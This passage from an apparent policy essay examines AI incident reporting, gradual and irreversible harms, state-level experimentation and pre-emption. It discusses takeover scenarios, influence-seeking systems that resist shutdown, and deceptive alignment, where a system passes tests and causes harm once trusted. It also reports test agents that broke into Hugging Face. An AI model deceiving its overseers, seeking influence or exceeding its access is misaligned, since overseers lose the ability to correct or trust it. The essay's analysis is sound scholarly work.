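The White House then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and its new AI task force told an official to design a process for this. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. An event can count even if it harms no outsider, and developers can report near misses too. This definition covers the cases that California's threshold excluded, but companies can ignore the guidance.

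Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. Aviation reduced this problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes, and GovAI recommends that governments try something similar for AI developers. But such protection might let a company escape responsibility for carelessness by reporting an incident promptly.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some of its proposals predate the incidents. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require incidents to be reported within seven days of discovery (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

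Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November one of its sponsors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The European Commission said it remained in close contact with OpenAI about the German wiki, but it had announced no enforcement step when TNW reported on the case.

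Australia responded most directly. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it ordered after the Medicare breach. It plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It will also consider a new criminal offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the bill should reach parliament in 2027. The federal police have not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody has formally reported a crime.

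The breach was only one cause of this plan. Albanese had announced national AI standards in July, and parliament set up its committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government learned of the breach in September. The incident probably made the plan stricter and more specific, particularly on reporting, but Australia would have considered AI legislation without it.

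Even if parliament passed the bill in January 2027, more than six months would have passed since the breach, long enough for METR's time horizon to double nearly twice at the latest rate. The new regulator would also need staff who could investigate a frontier model. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government where in its plan those people were.

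## Why gradual progress can still bring large or irreversible harm

Slow AI progress is evidence only about how quickly harms will arrive. How large they become, whether people notice them growing and whether society can undo them are separate questions, though people often assume that a gradual harm will also be small, noticeable and reversible. Regulating nationally first and correcting mistakes later works for harms that people can see in time and still reverse.

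### Slow harms from older technologies

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. A year later, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. Sales stopped until 1926, when a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. The larger harm came from exhaust fumes, which exposed whole populations to low levels of lead and damaged children's brains. No doctor could trace one child's lower test scores to traffic, so the exposure continued for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The lead in people's blood fell quickly once countries removed it from fuel, but adults who had breathed it in as children did not recover from the damage.

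The refinery deaths were the kind of small, visible case expected under premise 2. They drew attention to the danger to workers but gave regulators little information about the danger to everyone else.

Antibiotic resistance has been easier to see. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in his Nobel lecture in 1945, and hospital laboratories can test for it. Each unnecessary prescription adds very little to the problem, yet researchers attributed about 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to resistant bacteria. Resistance can decline when doctors use a drug less, but slowly and unreliably, because bacteria can keep the resistance genes and pass them to other bacterial species.

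Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and emissions have risen for most of that time. Much of the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so even ending all emissions would not soon restore the old climate. Governments had decades of warning but did not act in time to prevent serious warming.

### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways AI could take control away from people without a sudden takeover at the start.

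One way gradual progress can cause large harm starts with trial and error, which works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes prevented, and a company can measure profit more easily than benefit to its customers. Machine learning lets organisations try far more ways of improving these numbers. At first, the numbers and the real goals may improve together. Later, the easiest way to improve the numbers may be to discourage people from reporting crimes, or to manipulate customers. People notice, choose better measures and restrict the worst practices. This works until the system becomes so complex that people need AI to find and judge the fixes, and that AI is also optimised for something measurable.

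Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and AI's growing influence would look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying.

The other scenario ends suddenly. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence would score well because doing so gets it more influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system in small steps, so the system might already do roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to plan this way.

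If influence-seeking systems spread, they would do useful work for years in business, government and the police. Companies would fix small failures as they came up. If they did this well, there might never be a medium-sized failure to warn people of the larger danger. Eventually, society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Good behaviour would then no longer gain the systems any more influence, and a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could set off such a failure.

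In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people could not simply take the work back from AI systems, because they would have no other workforce to turn to and the systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

### Damage that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a more general account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk arises when many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together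 may change the climate irreversibly.

Suppose a city runs its water supply with software, but could also rely on engineers who know how to work the valves by hand or on help from a neighbouring city. The software works well, so the city does not replace the engineers when they retire. A few years later, the neighbour closes the connecting pipe to save money. Neither decision causes harm that an incident database would record. But when the software then fails, the city has no water, whereas ten years earlier the same failure would have been an inconvenience.

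*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Kasirzadeh expects disturbances to spread between economic, political and military systems, but allows for partial recoveries. For example, a government might increase surveillance, meet resistance and respond with more surveillance.

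Her account shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so regulators may have a complete list of small harms and still not know how much resilience remains.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any jump in AI capability or any AI system planning to take over. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need people. A firm needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour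 has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. People overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Most people can no longer live on wages, and governments raise more of their revenue from the profits AI generates. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which need little tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Machines replace police officers and soldiers who might have refused an order. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws.

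The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are richer and safer than ever but have little say in where the economy or the state is heading. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can simply move the problem. If voters made the government tax AI companies and share out the money, for instance, citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government depended less on them. Their welfare would then rest on the government remaining responsive. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

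*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats such a loss as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues make a better case for the loss of influence than for its permanence, and critics have focused on what people would do as they saw their influence declining.

### Whether people would notice and resist

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, self-described rough notes posted on the Alignment Forum. According to the notes, the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. Wages might disappear, but some people would still own capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. People with money would still decide which culture sells. The heads of governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control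 themselves and, if researchers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes offer a guess that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but most people still could. If a few thousand owners and officials controlled an automated economy and police force, everyone else would have lost the ability to correct them.

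The notes also argue that work on gradual disempowerment can wait because people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond, whereas they may have no chance to respond to an AI takeover or a coup. This argument is plausible for harms that leave people able to respond, but least plausible when the harm is the loss of that ability.

In the LessWrong discussion *Gradual disempowerment*, a commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to change course while people were starving. Probably nothing would, as long as elections still decided what the government did. But people are not starving in the relative form of disempowerment, so the promise would attract fewer votes. In another discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argues that even perfectly loyal AI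 representatives might fail to solve collective-action problems, such as an arms race, in people's favour. The co-author is not certain, and thinks it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as passive. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers struck in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now affected are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the EU, China and the United States to absorb AI differently, because their institutions differ so much.

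These are good reasons to doubt that people everywhere will lose power smoothly, but weaker reasons to expect a safe outcome. Jedlička himself predicts serious social conflict and describes how early choices become hard to reverse. In addition, strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a general problem with correcting technologies after the fact. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

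Technologies become entrenched for ordinary reasons. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) mentions the cost of replacing them and the habits that users have built around them. Suppose a benefits office hands its casework to an AI system and dismisses 90 of its 100 caseworkers. In the first month, it could rehire most of them. Five years later, an audit finds that the system wrongly rejects many disabled applicants. The supplier may be able to correct the model overnight, but the office can no longer do without it, because the former caseworkers have other jobs, nobody has trained replacements, and other agencies' software relies on the system's output.

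Factory owners who had rearranged their buildings around electric motors could not easily return to steam. If AI spreads in the same way, slow adoption will give governments more time before organisations commit to it, but the reorganisation that makes AI productive will also make it harder to remove.

The dilemma weakens the case for waiting and correcting mistakes later, because decisive evidence may arrive only when correction has become very difficult. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this to a pandemic, in which closing a border early, on poor information, may keep a disease out, but waiting for good information may make the closure much less effective. Law also lags behind technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies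 had deployed it widely.

Early regulation suffers from the same dilemma. A legislature that acts first has to guess what the harm will be, and companies and officials then build habits around its rules, as they do around technology. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that some early efforts to regulate cyber activities over-extended. Collingridge's dilemma therefore supports one half of premise 6 and undermines the other, because early rules will probably contain errors, but waiting can do harm even while nothing visibly goes wrong.

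Collingridge thought the problem could be overcome, and he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. One way to do this is to keep change affordable before anyone knows what change will be needed. For example, the benefits office could keep the skills of 30 caseworkers up to date, or buy only systems it can replace with a competitor's. Such measures cost money every year and may never prove useful, so a government looking for savings will be tempted to drop them.

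### A clean record that misleads

A long record without accidents is weak evidence about very rare events, and even weaker if a system behaves differently when the stakes are high. This can happen without deception, as when a trading program works for years in calm markets but fails in its first financial crisis because its training data included no crises. In the more worrying case, called deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during testing and early use, then causes harm once people have trusted it with enough power.

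Imagine 100 AI systems, of which 89 are reliable, ten misbehave whenever they can, and one behaves perfectly until it controls something important. Low-stakes tests expose the ten, so nobody gives them more responsibility. That leaves 90 systems, one of them dangerous, so the share of dangerous systems falls from 11% to about 1.1%. More tests of the same kind would not lower that share, because the last dangerous system passes all of them.

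Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a system must earn access to consequential decisions by performing reliably in lesser ones. This is a good answer to worries about systems like their paperclip-fetching robot, which would fail early. It does not address deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system would also perform reliably in the lesser decisions and so earn access.

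Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception separately, as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some of it. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use AI to detect deception by other AI, and add safeguards outside the model. Christiano doubts that developers will keep this advantage. In *What failure looks like*, he argues that people can suppress influence-seeking only while they understand more than the system does, and that automated monitors may start to seek influence too. The disagreement depends largely on whether tools for examining models improve as fast as the models do.

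American regulators advise banks to make employees in sensitive positions take two consecutive weeks off each year, however good their record, so that somebody else handles their accounts and may discover a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor list financial controls among the layers of protection around consequential decisions. These layers are a stronger defence than access earned through a good record, because they still work if the record is misleading.

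Earned access also depends on someone recognising when a decision has become consequential. Suppose 1,000 hospitals let the same model order their routine supplies, and each rightly judges that a mistake in its own orders would be minor. If the model fails at all of them in the same week during an epidemic, it could cause a national shortage, even though nobody decided to trust it with the national supply. Some systems also reach important targets without earning access, as when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

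### Serious but not existential

Narayanan and Kapoor take slow social harms seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential. They compare these harms to the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. They add that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, whereas their own concern is the current path of capitalism.

The Industrial Revolution is only a partly reassuring precedent. Factory workers eventually won shorter hours and the vote, in part because employers and governments needed them. Future workers will have similar leverage only if AI leaves them work that others need. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with a growing share of jobs devoted to supervising AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove the supervisors, because firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind.

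The argument for correcting mistakes later can fail even if no slow harm is existential. A government that used AI surveillance to stay in power for 50 years would not end humanity, but many adults living under it would die before the mistake was corrected.

### Signs that correction is failing

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have by tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would show how much people had delegated, which is not the same as having lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, makes a similar distinction for individuals. Deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering, but it can become so if, for instance, it distorts a person's view of reality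 or leads to value judgements that are not really their own.

A more direct test is whether attempts to correct a problem work. If a court orders changes to an AI system and its harmful effects continue, correction has failed in that case. Other warning signs would be incidents that recur after a rule meant to prevent them, and governments that repeatedly exempt a system because they cannot manage without it. Organisations could also switch a system off for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators. If the drill became more disruptive every year, the organisation would be losing its ability to work without the system, even if no accident had occurred.

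Such tests have to be repeated over years, since one result cannot show a trend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests long-term studies because small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority.

In the best-documented cases of 2026, the people responsible still corrected problems once they knew about them. Services Australia took its Medicare statistics website offline on the day it confirmed the flaw, and OpenAI slowed some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. But these were easy cases, because Australia could manage for a while without a statistics website and OpenAI could resume its training later. The clearest evidence that correction had failed would be a case in which a government knew about a serious harm, had the legal power to stop it, and left the system running because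 too much depended on it.

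## What can be learned when jurisdictions try different rules

Premise 4 is that we can learn which rules work when different places try different ones. The idea is much older than AI, and its best-known statement comes from a court case about the sale of ice.

### From Brandeis to experimentalist governance

In the 1920s Oklahoma began to require a licence to sell ice. Ernest Liebmann went into the business without one, and in 1932 the US Supreme Court barred the state from enforcing the law against him (Teaching American History, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single state could "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country" (quoted in Center for the Study of Federalism, *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*). Americans have called the states "laboratories of democracy" ever since.

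A bad ice law in Oklahoma mostly hurts people who buy or sell ice there, so Brandeis could reasonably assume that the experiment put nobody else at risk. Premise 5 is the same assumption applied to AI. Brandeis's famous sentence also doesn't explain how other states would find out whether Oklahoma's law had worked.

Dorf and Sabel proposed that local governments should be broadly free to choose their own goals and methods, while regional and national bodies require them to share what they learn. Sabel and Zeitlin's *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011) describes a similar system, called experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies first agree on provisional goals and on ways to measure progress. Each local body then pursues the goals in its own way, reports its results, and lets its peers compare them with the results of other methods. Finally, the participants revise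 the goals and measures. In EU water policy, for example, governments share the goal of "good water status" and national authorities decide how to reach it.

Countries that pass different AI laws have only the local part of Sabel and Zeitlin's system. They have no common goals, no duty to report results to one another and no joint review. Sabel and Zeitlin think their system suits international problems especially well because no world government exists to impose uniform rules. They cite the 2008 UN convention on disability rights, which sets broad goals and has a yearly conference to review national data. They admit that such systems are hard to start, since governments may disagree about the goals and one powerful country may block a proposal. But a treaty of this kind would organise national experiments without replacing them, so the value of experiments is a poor reason to postpone it.

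### Sandboxes and pilot schemes

A regulatory sandbox is a smaller, planned experiment in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that a few firms can try a product for a limited time under close supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox for financial firms in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. In early 2026, under a similar programme, Utah let a company use AI to renew some prescriptions, with doctors checking the first renewals in each class of medicine. This lets the state look for errors in a small batch before it decides whether to allow many more.

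Results from a sandbox may not carry over to the whole market. Firms that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than those that don't, and a product may perform worse once nobody is watching it closely. A sandbox is also better suited to studying products than to studying dangers that arise while a laboratory is still training or testing a model.

A central government can also try different policies in different places. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, cite a survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in five years. One of them tested payments to encourage teenagers to stay in school, in 15 areas. Officials chose test sites that had suitable areas for comparison, or that would show how local conditions affected the outcome. Legislatures that pass different AI laws rarely plan for such comparisons.

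### When a difference between rules is informative

Suppose two states each have 100 cases of serious harm from companion chatbots per million users a year. One state passes a safety rule. A year later its rate is 60, while the other's is 90. The rate fell by 10 in the state without the rule, so the rule probably accounts for about 30 of the 40-case fall in the state that passed it.

For this conclusion to hold, both states must define harm the same way and have figures from before and after the rule, and somebody must compare them. The rule in one state must also not affect the other. If the chatbot company finds it simpler to sell the safer version everywhere, both rates fall to 60. The rule then appears to have done nothing, although it prevented 30 cases per million users in each state.

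This kind of independence is hard to achieve in AI because a frontier developer sells the same model in many markets and may apply one policy everywhere. If a developer writes a single safety plan to satisfy California, New York and the EU, nobody can tell which law improved it. Researchers could compare the developer's record before and after the first law, but its models would also have changed.

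Rules on local uses of AI are easier to compare. A Colorado rule on how hospitals use AI, for example, need not affect a hospital in Utah. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for hiring software or medical tools than for frontier models.

Different definitions cause problems even for local uses of AI. At a December debate reported by Keith, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned that states could define AI products differently. He was concerned about uncertainty for businesses, but inconsistent definitions would also make the states' results harder to compare.

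### Why governments may experiment too little

Even if a trial would be informative, each government may prefer that another one run it. Suppose a trial costs a state $3 million and has an even chance of finding a rule worth $4 million to every state that adopts it. The state that runs the trial expects to gain $2 million from it, so on average it loses $1 million. Ten states together would expect to gain $20 million, which makes the trial worthwhile for the group even though no state has a reason to go first.

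The classic version of this objection is Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). Cai and Treisman credit her with showing that uncoordinated local governments may wait for one another's results and waste effort on duplicate experiments. In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), Strumpf describes her model as one in which politicians are rewarded for doing better than their neighbours, and says he added the strategic waiting himself.

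In Strumpf's model, two regions choose between a familiar policy and an untested one in each of two periods. The untested policy has a lasting effect in each region, which may be similar in both, plus a random effect that changes from period to period. A trial in one region therefore gives the other some information, but not certainty. The more alike the regions are, the more useful a neighbour's trial is, and the stronger the temptation to wait for it. Adding more regions strengthens that temptation. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2012) points out that regions with different preferences have less reason to wait but also learn less from each other.

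Strumpf himself argues that if several untested policies are available, each government learns more by trying one that its neighbours have not tried, so local control may produce more experiments after all. Cai and Treisman reach the opposite result in a model where local governments all pick the most promising policy and duplicate one another. The theory does not settle which outcome is more likely.

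Politicians may also have personal reasons to experiment. *Laboratories of Democracy*, an article in the American Economic Journal, models politicians who gain disproportionately from an outstanding reputation. It finds that local politicians then try more diverse policies than national politicians do, provided policymaking is opaque. Even so, local control leads to more learning only if the districts are sufficiently alike. Callander and Harstad suggest a contest as a further incentive. If a central government will later harmonise policy, each state has a reason to develop the version that the government chooses.

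Outside organisations can make it easier for a state to go first. *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2021) argues that the usual account of how states innovate leaves out coordinated networks of these organisations. American state legislators have such a network for AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, and Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont, co-chair a national task force on state AI policy.

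American states seem willing to pass AI laws. A CCIA analysis cited by Broadband Breakfast counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Rose-Ackerman's objection applies better to evaluating laws than to passing them. Legislators get credit for passing a law, but a careful study of its effects takes years, may embarrass its sponsors and mostly helps other states, so a country can adopt many new rules without learning much from them.

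### What governments have tried

The main approaches differ enough to be worth comparing, but few have produced results.

| Jurisdiction | What it tried | Results by early December 2026 | What others copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A broad law based on risk, with extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | None for the high-risk rules, which the EU postponed | Colorado took a similar approach to high-risk AI in 2024, then abandoned it |
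| California | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | One clear gap: the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold | New York and Illinois use a similar framework |
| New York | Similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline | None; the law takes effect in January 2027 | Too early to tell |
| Illinois | A framework modelled on California's | No known evidence of effects | Too early to tell |
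| China | Separate binding rules for particular kinds of AI | Registrations of services, which are not a measure of harm | Others also require labels on AI content, but not clearly because of China |
| India | Guidelines, existing laws and sector regulators | Little evidence about the effect on harm | No clear case |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI bill; a public institute tests models with developers' cooperation | Detailed tests of models, but not of rules | Several countries founded similar institutes |

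The EU changed its AI law before it had results. The amending law of July 2026 delayed by 16 months the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and by a year the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU may have learned something about scheduling, but it could not have learned whether the delayed rules reduce harm, because they had not yet applied.

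Colorado did much the same. It passed its AI Act in 2024, then in May 2026 replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the people affected. The replacement came before any court had ruled on challenges from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original law had been due to take effect in June, so nobody will know how well it would have worked.

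Jules Polonetsky, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum, told Business Standard in March 2026 that places that regulated early and strictly felt they had gone too far. He thought it reasonable for India to go slowly while others adjusted their rules. India's guidelines of November 2025 rely largely on existing laws and sector regulators. Waiting in this way could save India from copying a mistake, but it is also what Strumpf's model predicts, and it brings no benefit if the countries that went first abandon their experiments early. The executive who told Shinde that India should be able to test foreign models wants that ability to come before any new law. He would then make rules binding first for uses such as hiring and credit, and later for models.

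China has come closest to revising its rules in steps. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and labels on AI-generated content in 2025. Later rules reused tools from earlier ones, including registration with the regulator. Officials may well have learned how to administer such rules, but outsiders have much less evidence on whether the rules reduced harm.

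The American frontier laws show how an idea can spread without evidence. The failed Utah bill and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act use the same threshold as California and New York, 10²⁶ computing operations, which President Biden had already used in a 2023 executive order. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, ten times lower. A common threshold is convenient for developers, but its spread is not evidence that it separates dangerous models from safe ones. In an extreme case of copying that Strumpf recalls, ten states adopted a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typing errors.

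### The American dispute over pre-emption

Congress can end some of these experiments, because federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order does not pre-empt state law by itself.

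The administration has still influenced state legislatures. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House told its majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed". MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee's frontier AI bill was gutted after a similar intervention, and that opponents of a Missouri bill warned the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding.

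Proposals in Congress have become less restrictive of states. A House draft covered in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators opposed the freeze. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would have barred new state duties on developers only in incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits, and it left states free to regulate companies that use AI. In a revised outline, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set only a minimum.

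By early December Trahan had not released the full text, and Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive law within a year.

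Schruers wants one national standard because differing state rules are costly, especially for small firms, and can conflict. For example, some state laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Fiefia replies that states can test approaches for Congress to build on, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so his defence of state experiments excludes those that could badly hurt people in other states.

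A federal minimum would end experiments with laxer rules and allow experiments with stricter ones. It could also give states common definitions and reports, which would make their results easier to compare. Which experiments states could run would depend largely on who decides whether a law is "more protective". A rule that requires faster but less detailed incident reports, for example, could count as either stronger or weaker.

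### Learning, imitation or retreat

So far, jurisdictions have copied each other or retreated more than they have learned from results. New York and Illinois followed California before anyone could know how well its law worked. The EU and Colorado weakened or delayed rules that had not yet taken effect. In Utah and Tennessee, the timing suggests that federal pressure mattered more than new evidence about the bills. Livermore warns in *The Perils of Experimentation* that governments can also learn about politics, such as which campaign methods work. Other Republican legislatures may have learned from Utah mainly what the White House will oppose.

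Pressure doesn't explain every decision. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting, possibly in response to the incidents that California's threshold missed. The timing alone doesn't prove that it was a response, but if it was, the bill would be one of the clearest cases of a legislature learning from another jurisdiction's rule.

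Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the date of each change with the date results became available. A change made before any results cannot be a response to them. They could also compare the laws' wording. If states that pass frontier laws in 2027 copy California's incident definition unchanged, they are probably imitating California, whereas a definition that covers the Hugging Face attack would suggest learning. Researchers could look for retreat by comparing similar bills in states that did and did not face threats to their funding.

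None of this would show whether the rules reduce harm. To find that out, researchers would need counts of incidents, a measure of how much people use the systems, and the delay between an incident and its discovery, from before and after each rule took effect. Even with that data, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may be hard to compare with California's 15-day deadline, because a developer that prepares a report for New York can send the same report to California at once.

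Governments could agree on common definitions and measures without agreeing on the rules themselves. *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, recommends small steps of this sort and gives the example of a UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. A technical forum began discussing the subject in 2018 and approved the regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, although neither belongs to the regional commission that produced it. A shared definition of an AI incident would be a more modest agreement than that regulation. Without a shared definition, governments that try different rules will have trouble telling which rules worked.

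## Regulatory arbitrage and races to the bottom between jurisdictions

Premise 5 is that the harm from lax rules falls mainly on the jurisdiction that adopts them. If that is true, a government that regulates AI poorly mostly harms its own citizens, who can vote it out, and foreigners have little reason to demand a treaty. If much of the harm falls on other countries, a government may keep its rules weak, and developers may avoid one country's strict rules by operating from another.

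### Arbitrage, races and the California effect

Companies engage in regulatory arbitrage when they move an activity, or arrange it on paper, so that a laxer jurisdiction's rules apply. In a race to the bottom, governments lower their standards because other governments do or might. Either can happen without the other. A state may keep a strict law and accept that some firms leave, or it may loosen its law for fear of losing firms even though none has moved.

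Developers can also race one another, for example by testing less because a competitor might release first. If they all work in one country, its government can end the race on its own. Regulation ended such races among American garment makers and meatpackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also mentions mining and early aviation.

Competition can also raise standards. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did. Congress let it keep stricter limits and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers learned to build cleaner cars so they could sell in California, and then had less reason to oppose strict limits elsewhere.

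The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread when the EU market is too large for companies to give up, EU regulators can enforce strict rules, and companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product than two. The rules must also protect something that can't easily move, such as consumers, because a company can move its office out of Europe but not its European customers. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them. *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (Smuha, 2021) identifies another reason for governments to compete by raising standards: regulation can provide legal certainty and encourage people to use AI.

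### Ways around a rule

A developer can escape rules on laboratories and employers by moving its staff. The start-up Manus moved its headquarters and core engineers from China to Singapore in 2025, although press reports linked the move to American investment restrictions rather than safety rules. A large laboratory would find this harder, because many employees would refuse to go and nearby competitors would hire them.

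Uber did move its self-driving car tests to escape a safety rule. In December 2016 it began testing in San Francisco without the permit that California required. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed the company. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, and the governor suspended the tests. This fits premise 5, since the harm occurred in the state with the looser rule, which then changed its policy.

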